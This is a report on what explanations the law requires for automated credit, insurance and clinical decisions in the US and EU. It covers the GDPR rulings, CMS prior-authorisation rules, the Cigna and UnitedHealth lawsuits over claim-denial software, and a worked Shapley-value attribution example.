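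Suppose again that clerks send more second requests to applicants with foreign documents. Before July, one of those applicants could have argued under Regulation B that fact C disadvantaged people by national origin, without proving intent. Now they would need evidence of intent, or another law. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, from the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, points to the Fair Housing Act for home loans and to state laws for other credit. The group predicts that lenders will more often ask certain borrowers for extra documents. It gives no data for this, but the practice is close to the one in the example.

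The amendment did not change section 1002.9, so lenders must still give the same reasons. But an applicant who learns from a notice that second requests counted against them now has fewer ways to use that information.

Opponents are challenging the amendment in two federal courts. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in the District of Columbia, arguing that the rule conflicts with the Act and that the CFPB gave the public too little time to comment. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second case in October. The National Consumer Law Center is one of the organisations representing these plaintiffs, so its account of the rule comes from a lawyer for one side.

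Other authorities still pay attention to the data lenders use. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending, PYMNTS reports. Fact B is an employment record. State rules may also add duties. *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Colorado has adopted AI rules whose definition of financial services expressly includes loan servicing and debt collection, which come after the loan decision.

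### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has specific protections for automated decisions, whether or not they are refusals. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Organisations may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. When they rely on a contract or consent, they must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

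Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The phrase is vague, and the words "an explanation of the decision reached" appear only in the preamble, which is not binding on its own. Lawyers therefore disagreed for years about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation.

Two rulings by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) have answered much of this. The first, in December 2023, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose score for a loan applicant had led a bank to refuse the loan. When the applicant asked how the score worked, SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The Court disagreed. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, it held that the score itself is an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding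 whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the bank would not know how the score worked and the agency, which did know, would not have to explain it.

Case 1 would fall under Article 22 even without this ruling, because nobody reviewed the refusal. The ruling matters more for lenders that have a clerk sign off on decisions. If the clerk signs almost every refusal that the score suggests, the lender is probably still drawing strongly on the score. The Court set no percentage, so a lender whose clerk overrules one refusal in five can't be certain whether it meets that test. Under the ruling, a vendor that scores applicants as its own service, as SCHUFA does, would have to provide the explanation itself, while a lender that runs a purchased model on its own account would have to provide it instead of the vendor.

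### What Dun & Bradstreet had to explain

The second ruling, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), deals with what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman whom the judgment calls CK, because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the assessment. The agency went to court, claiming a trade secret.

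The information the agency gave CK did not fit what had happened to her. The agency said it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", and the score it sent her showed very good credit standing. Yet the operator had refused her because of an assessment it had received.

An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019, but she had to go back to court to enforce the ruling. The judge appointed an expert to work out what information the agency owed her. The expert wanted CK to receive the data used about her, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. The expert also wanted her to receive a list of the scores that the same formula had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the agency's answer.

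The CJEU instead held that CK was entitled to a concise and easily understood explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. She had to be able to understand which of her personal data the agency had used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she should also understand how it had used them. The complexity of the calculations does not excuse a company from explaining them.

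The right to an explanation is meant to let people challenge a decision, and few people could do that with a complex formula. The Court held that neither such a formula nor a detailed account of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. It suggested that a national court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the ruling, presents this kind of explanation as mandatory, but the judgment leaves room for others.

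For case 1, an adequate explanation might read as follows:

> We used your debt ratio, your time in your current job and the number of times we asked you for documents. Our software estimated a 70% risk that you would not repay, and we refuse applications above 45%. We would have approved yours if your debt ratio had been 40% or less, or if you had been in your job for at least a year.

This tells the applicant more than a US notice has to. It gives the limits and shows that either change alone would have been enough. It also mentions the second request for documents, although it did not decide the outcome, because the applicant is entitled to know which data the lender used. With only the last sentence, the applicant would not learn about that request.

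The words "actually applied" require the explanation to be faithful, but it is harder for an applicant to check that an explanation is faithful than to demand one that is. CK can see the personal data held about her, including the profile that the operator received, and correct any errors. If that profile differs from the one the agency first showed her, the agency has to explain the difference. She has no general right to see the formula or other people's scores to test the explanation herself.

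A company that regards part of the information as a trade secret, or as other people's personal data, must give that part to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law generally ruled out access that would compromise a trade secret, but the CJEU held that EU law doesn't allow this. The compromise is reasonable in principle, but someone who suspects a false explanation may have to bring a complaint or a lawsuit. CK won her first court decision in 2019 and was still arguing about its enforcement in 2025.

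The GDPR generally gives a company one month to answer such a request, plus up to two more months if the request is complex. Companies must also give people general information about automated decisions when collecting their data, without being asked.

### Newer European rules

The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive is more specific to lending. Article 18 covers creditworthiness assessments that involve automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision. The consumer can ask the lender to explain the assessment clearly, including the logic and risks of the automated processing, and to review it. National laws under the directive were due to apply from 20 November 2026. For most ordinary consumer loans, this is probably now the more useful right, because the borrower doesn't have to show that software made the decision alone.

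Article 86 of the Artificial Intelligence Act, the EU's general law on AI, creates a third right. It applies when an organisation relies on the output of a high-risk AI system for a decision that significantly affects a person, and that person believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask for an explanation of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The law counts systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud.

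Article 86 comes closest to requiring an explanation of the process as well as the model. In case 1, a lender explaining the software's role would have to mention that the score led to a refusal without human review, which an applicant can't learn from a list of factors. But the article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so the GDPR or the credit directive would often apply instead.

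Its start date is unclear. The Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in June the EU moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring, according to *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) by Leaseurope, which represents the leasing industry. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, so on a literal reading it may have applied since August. But the right depends on a system counting as high-risk, and the provisions that classify systems seem to have been postponed too. Lenders will probably plan for December 2027, and until then a refused borrower is better off relying on the other two laws.

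The GDPR may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which fully automated decisions are allowed. The new text would clarify that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it, which would make it easier for lenders to justify automating refusals. Applicants would keep their rights to human intervention and to contest the decision.

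### What bank supervisors ask

Supervisors need to know whether a bank understands its models well enough to rely on them, which is a different question from why the bank refused one applicant. In the United States, they have mostly addressed this question through guidance on model risk management, which covers how a bank validates, documents and monitors its models. The main text was a 2011 letter, SR 11-7, until the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced it on 17 April 2026. Two other bank regulators issued the same guidance.

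The new text covers how banks develop, test, validate and monitor models, including those they buy from vendors. Validation includes checking whether a model is conceptually sound and comparing its forecasts with what happened. The text would cover the vendor's model in case 1 even though the lender can't see inside it. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, states that the guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets and sets no enforceable standards. Supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it.

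The definition of a model also excludes fixed rules with no statistical basis. In case 1, it therefore covers the software that estimates the risk, but it may not cover the workflow rule that refuses everything above 0.45. A validator could approve the model without asking who chose the cut-off or why nobody reviews the refusals.

The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the regulators consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". The regulators plan to ask banks and others for information about how banks use AI. In the meantime, the guidance could cover a bank's conventional scoring model but not an AI agent that combines the model's score with other evidence. A bank whose agent refuses a loan still has to give the actual reasons in the adverse action notice, but it may struggle to find them if it has not validated the agent.

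*Managing explanations*, a 2025 paper by Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, finds that few authorities have explicit rules on explaining AI models, and that the requirement is usually implicit in general guidance on model risk. It was published by the Financial Stability Institute, a part of the Bank for International Settlements that works with financial supervisors. Banks must justify their choice of model, document how it works and have independent reviewers challenge it. These requirements assume that somebody can follow the model's reasoning, which is hard with complex models such as deep neural networks. Banks can use post-hoc explanation methods, but the paper warns that these can be inaccurate, unstable or misleading.

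The paper proposes that supervisors openly accept a trade-off between explainability and performance. A bank could use a model that it can only partly explain if the model performs better and the bank adds adequate safeguards. Supervisors could be stricter about models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold, either by limiting complex models to certain kinds of risk or by setting a minimum for the result.

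This seems sensible for a model that forecasts a bank's overall losses, since the bank can compare the forecasts with later results and bears much of the harm from a mistake. It works less well for refusing individual loans, where the applicant bears the harm and the bank has no later result to check. US law doesn't allow the trade-off here either, because a lender must state its actual principal reasons however accurate its model is. A supervisor could therefore accept a model that the lender cannot lawfully use to refuse a loan.

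The table sets out who is owed what under each set of rules.

| Who is owed | What they are owed | How specific | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant, US | Principal reasons for the refusal | The factors actually considered or scored, but not how or why they counted | 30 days after the application is complete; if the notice only mentions the right to reasons, 30 days after a request made within 60 days |
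| Applicant with an incomplete file, US | A refusal for incompleteness, or a written list of what is missing and a deadline for sending it | The information needed | 30 days after the lender receives the application |
| Consumer refused because of a credit report, US | The credit score used and the key factors that lowered it | Up to four factors, or five if recent enquiries are one of them | With notice of the refusal |
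| Person subject to a fully automated decision, EU | The procedure and principles actually applied to their data | Enough to understand which data counted and to contest the result; no need for the full algorithm | One month after a request, or up to three if it is complex |
| Consumer credit applicant, EU | An explanation and review of an assessment that involved automated processing | The logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision | On request, under national laws due to apply from 20 November 2026 |
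| Person affected by a high-risk AI system, EU | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | "Clear and meaningful" | On request, from August 2026 or December 2027 depending on how one reads the law |
| Data protection authority or court, EU | Information that a company withholds as a trade secret or as other people's data | Enough to weigh the interests on both sides | When the company claims protection |
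| Bank supervisor, US | Evidence that the bank has validated and monitors its models | In proportion to the bank's size and the model's risk; not enforceable, and generative and agentic AI are excluded | No fixed date |

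## The reasons owed to patients and clinicians

American insurers must usually give a reason when they refuse to pay for a treatment, as lenders must when they refuse a loan. The patient's doctor then has to answer that reason with medical evidence, often within days, while the treatment is on hold. The rules for insurers depend on who pays for the coverage. When doctors use software to treat patients, separate rules determine what they can learn about how it works. In the European Union, patients and borrowers facing automated decisions rely mainly on the GDPR and the AI Act.

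### From request to appeal

Suppose the patient in the earlier radiotherapy example has a Medicare Advantage plan. Private insurers sell these plans as an alternative to Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. Since 1 January 2026, the plans have had to follow CMS-0057-F, a rule from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare. The case might go as follows, with invented dates.

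| Date | Step | What the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March 2026 | The hospital sends the request | A decision by 9 March, or within 72 hours if the case is urgent |
| 4 March | The insurer asks for a missing report | |
| 6 March | The hospital sends it | |
| 9 March | The insurer refuses | A specific reason |
| By 13 May | The patient or doctor appeals to the insurer | An appeal within 65 days of the date on the notice |
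| Up to 30 days later | The insurer decides the appeal | A different doctor from the one who refused; 72 hours if urgent |
| After that | An outside reviewer looks at the case | The insurer must forward any refusal it upholds |

If the outside reviewer also refuses, the patient can go to an administrative law judge, then to the Medicare Appeals Council and finally to a federal court.

CMS's page *Prior Authorization API* lists three permitted responses to an electronic request. The insurer can approve the request and state when the approval ends, refuse it with a specific reason, or ask for more information. Asking for the missing report is therefore lawful, although the hospital still has no decision.

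The seven-day limit is shorter than the limit of up to 14 days that some Medicare Advantage and Medicaid plans previously had for a standard request (Axios, 2024). An insurer can still get an extension of up to 14 days, according to the law firm Manatt's *CMS Final Rule Requires Payers to Modify Prior Authorization, Create New APIs* (2024), so a slow case can take three weeks.

The rule leaves out many patients. It applies to Medicare Advantage, Medicaid and the children's insurance programme (the last two for people on low incomes), and plans on the federal insurance marketplace. The American Society of Hematology says the rule excludes all drugs, traditional Medicare and commercial insurers. Marketplace plans must give the reason, but Healthcare Finance News reports that the time limits don't apply to them.

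Most working-age Americans have health coverage through an employer, and an older Labor Department regulation governs those plans. The insurer must give the specific reason for a denial and the plan provision behind it. If it relied on an internal guideline or protocol, it must supply a copy or offer one free of charge. If it denied the claim on medical grounds, it must also explain the clinical judgment or offer to. On paper, a patient with an employer plan can therefore learn more about the rule behind a denial than a Medicare Advantage patient can under CMS-0057-F.

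### What CMS accepts as specific

CMS declined to define "specific reason" but gave examples. In those Manatt reports, an insurer could cite the plan provision or coverage criteria behind the denial, explain "how documentation did not support a plan of care", or describe in its own words why it considers the service unnecessary. It could also cite records showing that the patient has already had a similar service. The radiotherapy doctor would be in a quite different position depending on which of these reasons the insurer gave.

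| Reason the insurer might give | What the doctor could do |
|---|---|
| "Not covered under section 4.2 of the plan" | Read the section and guess which part applies |
| "Our criteria allow 15 sessions at this stage of disease, and you asked for 25" | Argue the medical case for 25, or ask for fewer |
| "The records do not support the planned dose" | Send the missing evidence, if the insurer has named it |
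| "The patient had this treatment in January" | Correct the record |

Only the reasons in the second and fourth rows show the doctor exactly what to dispute. The first might still satisfy CMS, because its examples include a reference to the plan provision. The insurer can also give the reason by phone, in which case the only written record may be the hospital staff's notes.

Before the rule, the information in denials varied by insurer, according to another law firm's summary, McDermott Will & Emery's *CMS Final Rule Impacts Payers’ Approval and Denial Practices*. Medicare Advantage plans already had to give patients the specific reasons in writing. The new requirement is mainly for the hospital or doctor who made the request, and Axios describes its purpose as making it easier to resubmit the request or appeal the denial.

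CMS's examples refer to provisions on which the insurer based the denial, so an invented reason would not qualify. But none of them requires the insurer to disclose that software flagged the request for scrutiny or recommended the refusal, so an insurer can comply by naming the medical criterion without mentioning the software. A lender, by contrast, must name the factors its model scored, even when they look odd.

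In late 2024, CMS proposed that Medicare Advantage plans using AI or other automated systems must ensure that these preserve fair access to care and do not discriminate. The final rule of April 2025 left out these AI guardrails, and the American Society of Hematology notes that it also did not address several proposals on prior authorisation. CMS left open the possibility of regulating AI later. The AI proposal was about unequal treatment and would not have made insurers explain their software, so its omission matters less for the reasons owed to patients and clinicians than it may seem.

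### Denials and appeals in 2024

The best figures on these decisions come from insurers' reports to CMS, which the health policy organisation KFF analyses each year. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) counts 52.8 million decisions. Insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests, or 7.7%, up from 6.4% the year before. They refused about three-quarters of these completely and approved part of the rest, such as 10 of 14 therapy sessions.

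Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the 4.1 million denials, or about 470,000, and insurers overturned 80.7% of those at least in part. Insurers therefore fully or partly reversed about 380,000 denials, or 9% of the total. Nobody knows how many of the other denials would have survived an appeal. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 80.7% rate shouldn't be applied to all denials.

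The data on these reversals, which critics of AI in insurance often cite, can't show that AI caused the original denials. Insurers report totals for each contract with CMS, without recording whether software was involved in a decision or which treatment the patient needed. KFF also points out that some first requests may have lacked the documents to justify the service, so a reviewer who denied an incomplete request and approved the complete one did not necessarily make an error. The reversal rate exceeded 80% every year from 2019 to 2024. If insurers were adopting more AI over that period and AI were the main source of wrong denials, one might expect the rate to have risen.

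Comparing insurers doesn't settle the matter either. UnitedHealth, which patients have sued over its software, denied 12.8% of requests, the highest share among the large insurers. Elevance denied 4.2%, the lowest. But UnitedHealth handled 1.0 requests per member and Elevance 3.0, because insurers require approval for different services. That works out to about 13 denials per 100 members at both companies and at Humana, which denied 5.8% of 2.2 requests per member. UnitedHealth may deny a higher share simply because it requires approval only for the services it is most likely to refuse.

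A study of whether software causes wrong denials would have to compare similar requests that software did and did not flag, then examine the insurer's reason for each reversal. Insurers' event logs might support such a study, but insurers don't publish them. CMS is running a pilot in 2026 that collects data by plan and type of service, and it expects to extend the pilot to all plans in 2027. The data should show where denials are concentrated, though KFF doesn't mention any plan to record the use of AI.

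### A criterion and a prediction

Medicare covers a stay in a skilled nursing facility after a hospital stay if, among other things, the patient needs skilled nursing or therapy every day. "She can walk and climb stairs safely and no longer needs daily therapy" is therefore a reason to end coverage. The reason is specific to her, and her therapist can dispute it with last week's notes.

Some insurers also have software that estimates how many days of care a patient will need by comparing them with past patients. Suppose it predicts that a woman will need 17 days because ten similar patients needed 9, 10, 12, 13, 14, 15, 16, 19, 25 and 37 days, which average 17. The prediction is correct as an average, but an insurer that ended cover on day 17 would cut off three of those ten while they still needed care. The woman can't refute the prediction with her own record, because the prediction describes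 other people.

The estimate can still help a hospital plan a discharge or help an insurer decide when to review a case again. In February 2024, CMS told Medicare Advantage plans that they may use software to predict the length of a stay, but that the prediction alone cannot justify ending coverage. Under a rule that took effect for 2024, these plans can't apply stricter coverage standards than traditional Medicare does, and a physician or another suitable professional must review any denial made on medical grounds.

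The two are harder to separate in practice. A reviewer may open the file on day 17 because of the estimate, expect the patient to be ready to leave, and find a criterion that seems to fit. The notice would then give a specific, possibly correct medical reason, even though the estimate had set the date. This resembles the lender that cites the applicant's short time at an address after the model has refused the loan. An auditor could check for this by measuring how often cover ends on the predicted day and how often reviewers extend it.

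### The Cigna lawsuit

In *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, which began in California in July 2023, patients challenge a system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. PxDx handles claims for payment, so a denial can leave the patient with a bill for a test they have already had. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna says PxDx speeds up the approval of covered services and picks out claims whose diagnosis codes don't match its coverage policies. It says a medical director then looks at the codes, the policy and other basic information, and can approve the denial.

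The patients allege that the doctors' part was a formality. Their complaint repeats a report by the news organisation ProPublica that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 requests in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. If so, the denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time in total. Cigna disputes the figure. In its formal answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm", although most people would use that word for a procedure that compares codes against a list.

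The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let part of the case continue. The judge dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. He allowed the claim that Cigna had breached its duties to members, since their plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. Cigna had argued that its doctors did decide, but the judge found that the promise could not mean that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He assumed the patients' allegations were true, as judges do at this stage, so the ruling doesn't establish how PxDx worked.

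The order found that three of the six patients, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named, could not show that PxDx had handled their claims. A Cigna medical officer stated that the company sends a separate letter for every PxDx denial, listing the services, the diagnosis codes and the coverage policy, and that no such letters existed for these three. They had no evidence to the contrary. One of the other patients received a letter indicating that PxDx had reviewed his claims, but he says he learned about the practice only from the ProPublica article.

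If Cigna's description is right, PxDx's denials are easy to explain. "This diagnosis code is not on the list for this test" is a reason anyone can follow, and it is the actual reason for the denial. The patients complain that nobody with medical training considered whether the list suited their case, and a more detailed explanation of the software would not address that complaint.

The case is still some way from trial. Two named patients remained in August 2026, when both sides asked the court for later deadlines in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Under the proposed dates, the patients would ask the court by 29 October to let them represent everyone in the same position, and written arguments on that request would end in March 2027. A similar case against Cigna is under way in Connecticut.

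### The UnitedHealth lawsuit

The second case is closer to the 17-day example. In November 2023, the families of several Medicare Advantage members sued UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a program from its subsidiary naviHealth. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) summarises their allegations. The families say that nH Predict estimates how much care a patient needs after leaving hospital by comparing them with similar patients, and that UnitedHealth used the estimate in place of its doctors' judgment. They also allege that employees had to follow the estimate or risk losing their jobs.

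The first-named plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group accepts that he was hospitalized in May 2022, that his records show a fractured leg and ankle, and that it did not cover his care after the denial. It denies that nH Predict made coverage decisions. Potter, a former Cigna executive who now campaigns against the insurance industry, writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (2026) that the company paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and that the family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

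Many reports about the case mention a "90% error rate". As Potter explains, the complaint alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were overturned, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, with no information on the other 9,980. UnitedHealth also argues that some of the complaint's appeal data seems to cover the whole Medicare Advantage market.

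A US Senate investigation of October 2024 provides stronger evidence, finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this type of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That fits the families' account, but the software arrived together with naviHealth's staff and procedures, so the timing alone can't show which of them raised the rate. Potter also cites reports of internal documents that set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the projected days. If the families can prove that, it would be hard to argue that the estimate was only a guide.

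UnitedHealth's account of the tool has become more specific. According to the 2025 ruling, the company denied any use of nH Predict. By 2026 it was giving the court evidence that naviHealth does not use the program for rehabilitation or long-term hospitals, and the dispute had narrowed to nursing facilities. The company maintains that medical directors make the decisions, as it also told The Minnesota Star Tribune for *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025).

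Most of the families' claims failed because federal Medicare law overrides state law on how these plans operate. Two claims, both about breach of contract, survived. UnitedHealth states in its plan documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make decisions about care, so the court doesn't need to apply state insurance rules to compare that promise with what happened.

Normally the families would also have had to finish a four-level appeal before suing. For care that is about to end, the levels are two reviews by an independent quality organisation, a hearing before an administrative law judge and a hearing before the Medicare Appeals Council. The judge waived this requirement because the families allege that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal, and that it paid the few claims that got close to the last level so that none reached a court.

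The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued by a magistrate judge in March, requires UnitedHealth to disclose documents about how nH Predict works, what it was for, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, and how an internal AI board oversaw it. The company can withhold the program's data, rules and source code, as well as the medical guidelines behind it. The families should therefore be able to find out how staff used the estimates, but not recalculate Lokken's estimate. That is probably enough for a contract claim about who made the decision, but a patient who wanted to show that the estimate itself was wrong would need more.

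The magistrate judge left open whether nH Predict made coverage decisions. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gives the families until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent other patients, with the case expected to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Humana, another large insurer that used naviHealth, faces a similar lawsuit. As of September 2026, no court had found that either PxDx or nH Predict unlawfully denied anyone care.

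### Laws that require a clinician to decide

California has long allowed only a licensed physician, or another health professional competent in the clinical issues, to deny care on grounds of medical necessity. The Cigna patients rely on this law for one of their remaining claims. SB 1120, in force since January 2025, adds rules for AI and other software. A tool must consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances, and it cannot base its decision solely on group data. It may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, and state regulators can inspect it.

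The ban on relying solely on group data is aimed at the problem with the 17 days. It is less clear how the ban applies to a model that compares the patient's age, diagnosis and mobility with those of thousands of other patients. The insurer could argue that the tool used her own details, and the patient could reply that it relied on group data for everything it concluded from them. A regulator would have to decide which description fits, but the requirement that a clinician make the final decision will probably matter more.

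Other states set different limits on automated denials. Since September 2025, Texas has prohibited automated systems from making a denial "wholly or partly." Nebraska's law, in force since January 2026, only bars an AI algorithm from being the sole basis for a denial. If a reviewer in Nebraska reads the file and gives some weight to a score, the insurer has complied. The same denial might be open to challenge in Texas.

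None of these three laws sets a minimum time for the clinician's review, so an insurer could try to comply with a quick signature. In the Cigna case, an early test of California's law, the judge thought a doctor who spends about a second on a claim could hardly be overseeing the algorithm. A regulator with access to event logs could routinely check for cursory reviews by looking at how long each file was open and how often reviewers disagreed with the software.

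State laws also leave out many patients. Federal law largely keeps states from regulating Medicare Advantage plans, which is why most of the claims against UnitedHealth failed. It also protects employers from state regulation when they pay their workers' medical costs directly. Patients in either group must rely on federal rules and on what their plan promises.

### Advice that a clinician can check

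Software also advises doctors on treatment, and there the law's concern is whether the doctor can judge the advice. In 2016 Congress exempted some of this software from the rules for medical devices, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces. To qualify, software has to meet all four of these conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as heart tracings.
- It works with medical information about a patient, or with general material such as treatment guidelines.
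- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not to the patient.
- Its maker intends the professional to be able to "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, and so not to rely primarily on them.

Software that fails any condition can count as a medical device, and its maker may need the FDA's permission to sell it.

For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends in its guidance that makers describe in plain language the intended patients, the information the software needs, how it arrives at its recommendations, and the data and tests behind it. The software should also show which patient details it used and flag any that are missing. For example, a program might recommend a lower dose of a drug because the patient's kidney test result is below the limit in a published guideline. The doctor can look up both the result and the guideline, and would reach the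 same recommendation without the program.

A model that combines 300 items from the patient's record into a risk score is much harder to fit into this test. The maker can describe the training data and report how often the model was right. That helps a doctor decide whether to trust the model in general, but it doesn't let the doctor check why this patient scored high. The law refers to the basis for the recommendations, which seems to call for more than a description of the method. Post-hoc explanations might fill the gap if they are faithful to the model.

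The FDA revised its guidance in January 2026. Under the 2022 version, software that gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options generally counted as a device. The agency now does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Makers no longer have to add pointless alternatives, but the fourth condition matters more, because a doctor can accept a single recommendation with a click instead of having to choose among several. That condition concerns what the maker intends, so a program can satisfy it even if most doctors never look at the basis for its recommendation. How clinicians respond to such advice has to be tested in experiments.

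Software that insurers use for coverage decisions is mostly exempt from this test because the same law excludes administrative software, including tools that determine eligibility for benefits or use past claims to predict how much care people will use. An estimate of expected days could therefore be subject to FDA oversight if a hospital used it to decide on treatment, but not if an insurer used it to decide on payment.

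### Decision support in health records

Doctors mostly see predictive models inside the electronic health record, where a score appears next to the patient's name. Since January 2025, a rule from the federal health technology office, known as HTI-1, has required federally certified record systems to let users look up 31 facts about each predictive model that the system's developer supplies. These include who developed and funded the model, its intended use and the uses to avoid, what data trained it, how well it performed in tests, whether anyone tested it on outside data, and how often the developer updates it.

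The list would help the hospital committee that decides whether to switch a model on. A doctor could use it to notice, for instance, that the developer trained the model on adults when the patient is 14. It doesn't explain individual scores, so a doctor who wants to know why this patient was scored as high risk needs some other explanation. The rule gives patients no right to see the list or to learn that a model scored them.

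In December 2025 the same office proposed removing the requirement as part of a wider plan to cut regulation. Without the requirement, hospitals could still ask for these facts when they negotiate a contract. Large hospital groups would probably get them, but a small rural hospital has little leverage over the company that supplies its records system.

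## Feature attribution: dividing a prediction among its inputs

A lender that must name the main reasons for a refusal has to know how much each input counted, which the score of 0.70 in case 1 doesn't show. Feature attribution methods divide a score among the inputs after the model has produced it. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (Yaacov, Blake and Chockler, 2026) names SHAP and LIME as the most popular methods for explaining process predictions.

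Both methods require only the ability to submit cases to a model and read its scores, so a lender can use them on a model it bought from a vendor. Many firms use models built by others. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of UK financial firms in which half said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties. The surveyed firms' most used explanation methods were SHAP and feature importance, which ranks a model's inputs across all its cases.

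### The Shapley formula

SHAP is based on a method from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a prize among the players who won it together, according to what each contributed. SHAP treats the inputs as the players and the difference between the case's score and a reference case's score as the prize.

The reference is an applicant with none of the three facts, who scores 0.10. The applicant in case 1 scores 0.70, which leaves 0.60 to divide among the facts. When the facts are added to the reference applicant one at a time, the amount each adds to the score depends on the order, because the facts reinforce each other. The debt ratio (A) adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.40 if it comes last. Shapley's solution is to average each fact's contribution over every possible order.

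| Order of adding the facts | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| A, C, B | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| B, A, C | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| B, C, A | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| C, A, B | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| C, B, A | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| **Average** | **0.283** | **0.183** | **0.133** |

The general formula for the share of input i is:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

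Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the others have the reference values. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. For the debt ratio, the formula gives ⅓ × 0.20 + ⅙ × 0.30 + ⅙ × 0.20 + ⅓ × 0.40, which is 0.283 again.

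The shares always add up to the gap between the two scores, and an input that never changes the score gets a share of zero. Both properties are attractive in a report to an auditor. But a share is an average over many imagined applicants, so it doesn't show what would happen to this applicant if one fact changed. Subtracting the share for time in the job (B) from 0.70 gives 0.517, which is still a refusal, but the model's actual score without fact B is 0.40, which is an approval.

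### The choice of reference

The lender has to choose a reference case for the formula. Suppose it compares the applicant with someone who has also been in their job for under a year, but who has a low debt ratio and got only one request for documents. That person scores 0.20, so there is 0.50 to divide. The debt ratio gets 0.35 and the second request gets 0.15. Time in the job (fact B) gets nothing because it is the same for both people. It is no longer a reason for the score, although the model and the applicant haven't changed.

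Other references make other facts disappear.

| Reference applicant | Reference score | Debt ratio (A) | Time in job (B) | Second request (C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three facts | 0.10 | 0.283 | 0.183 | 0.133 |
| Short time in job only | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Second request only | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |
| High debt ratio and second request | 0.40 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |

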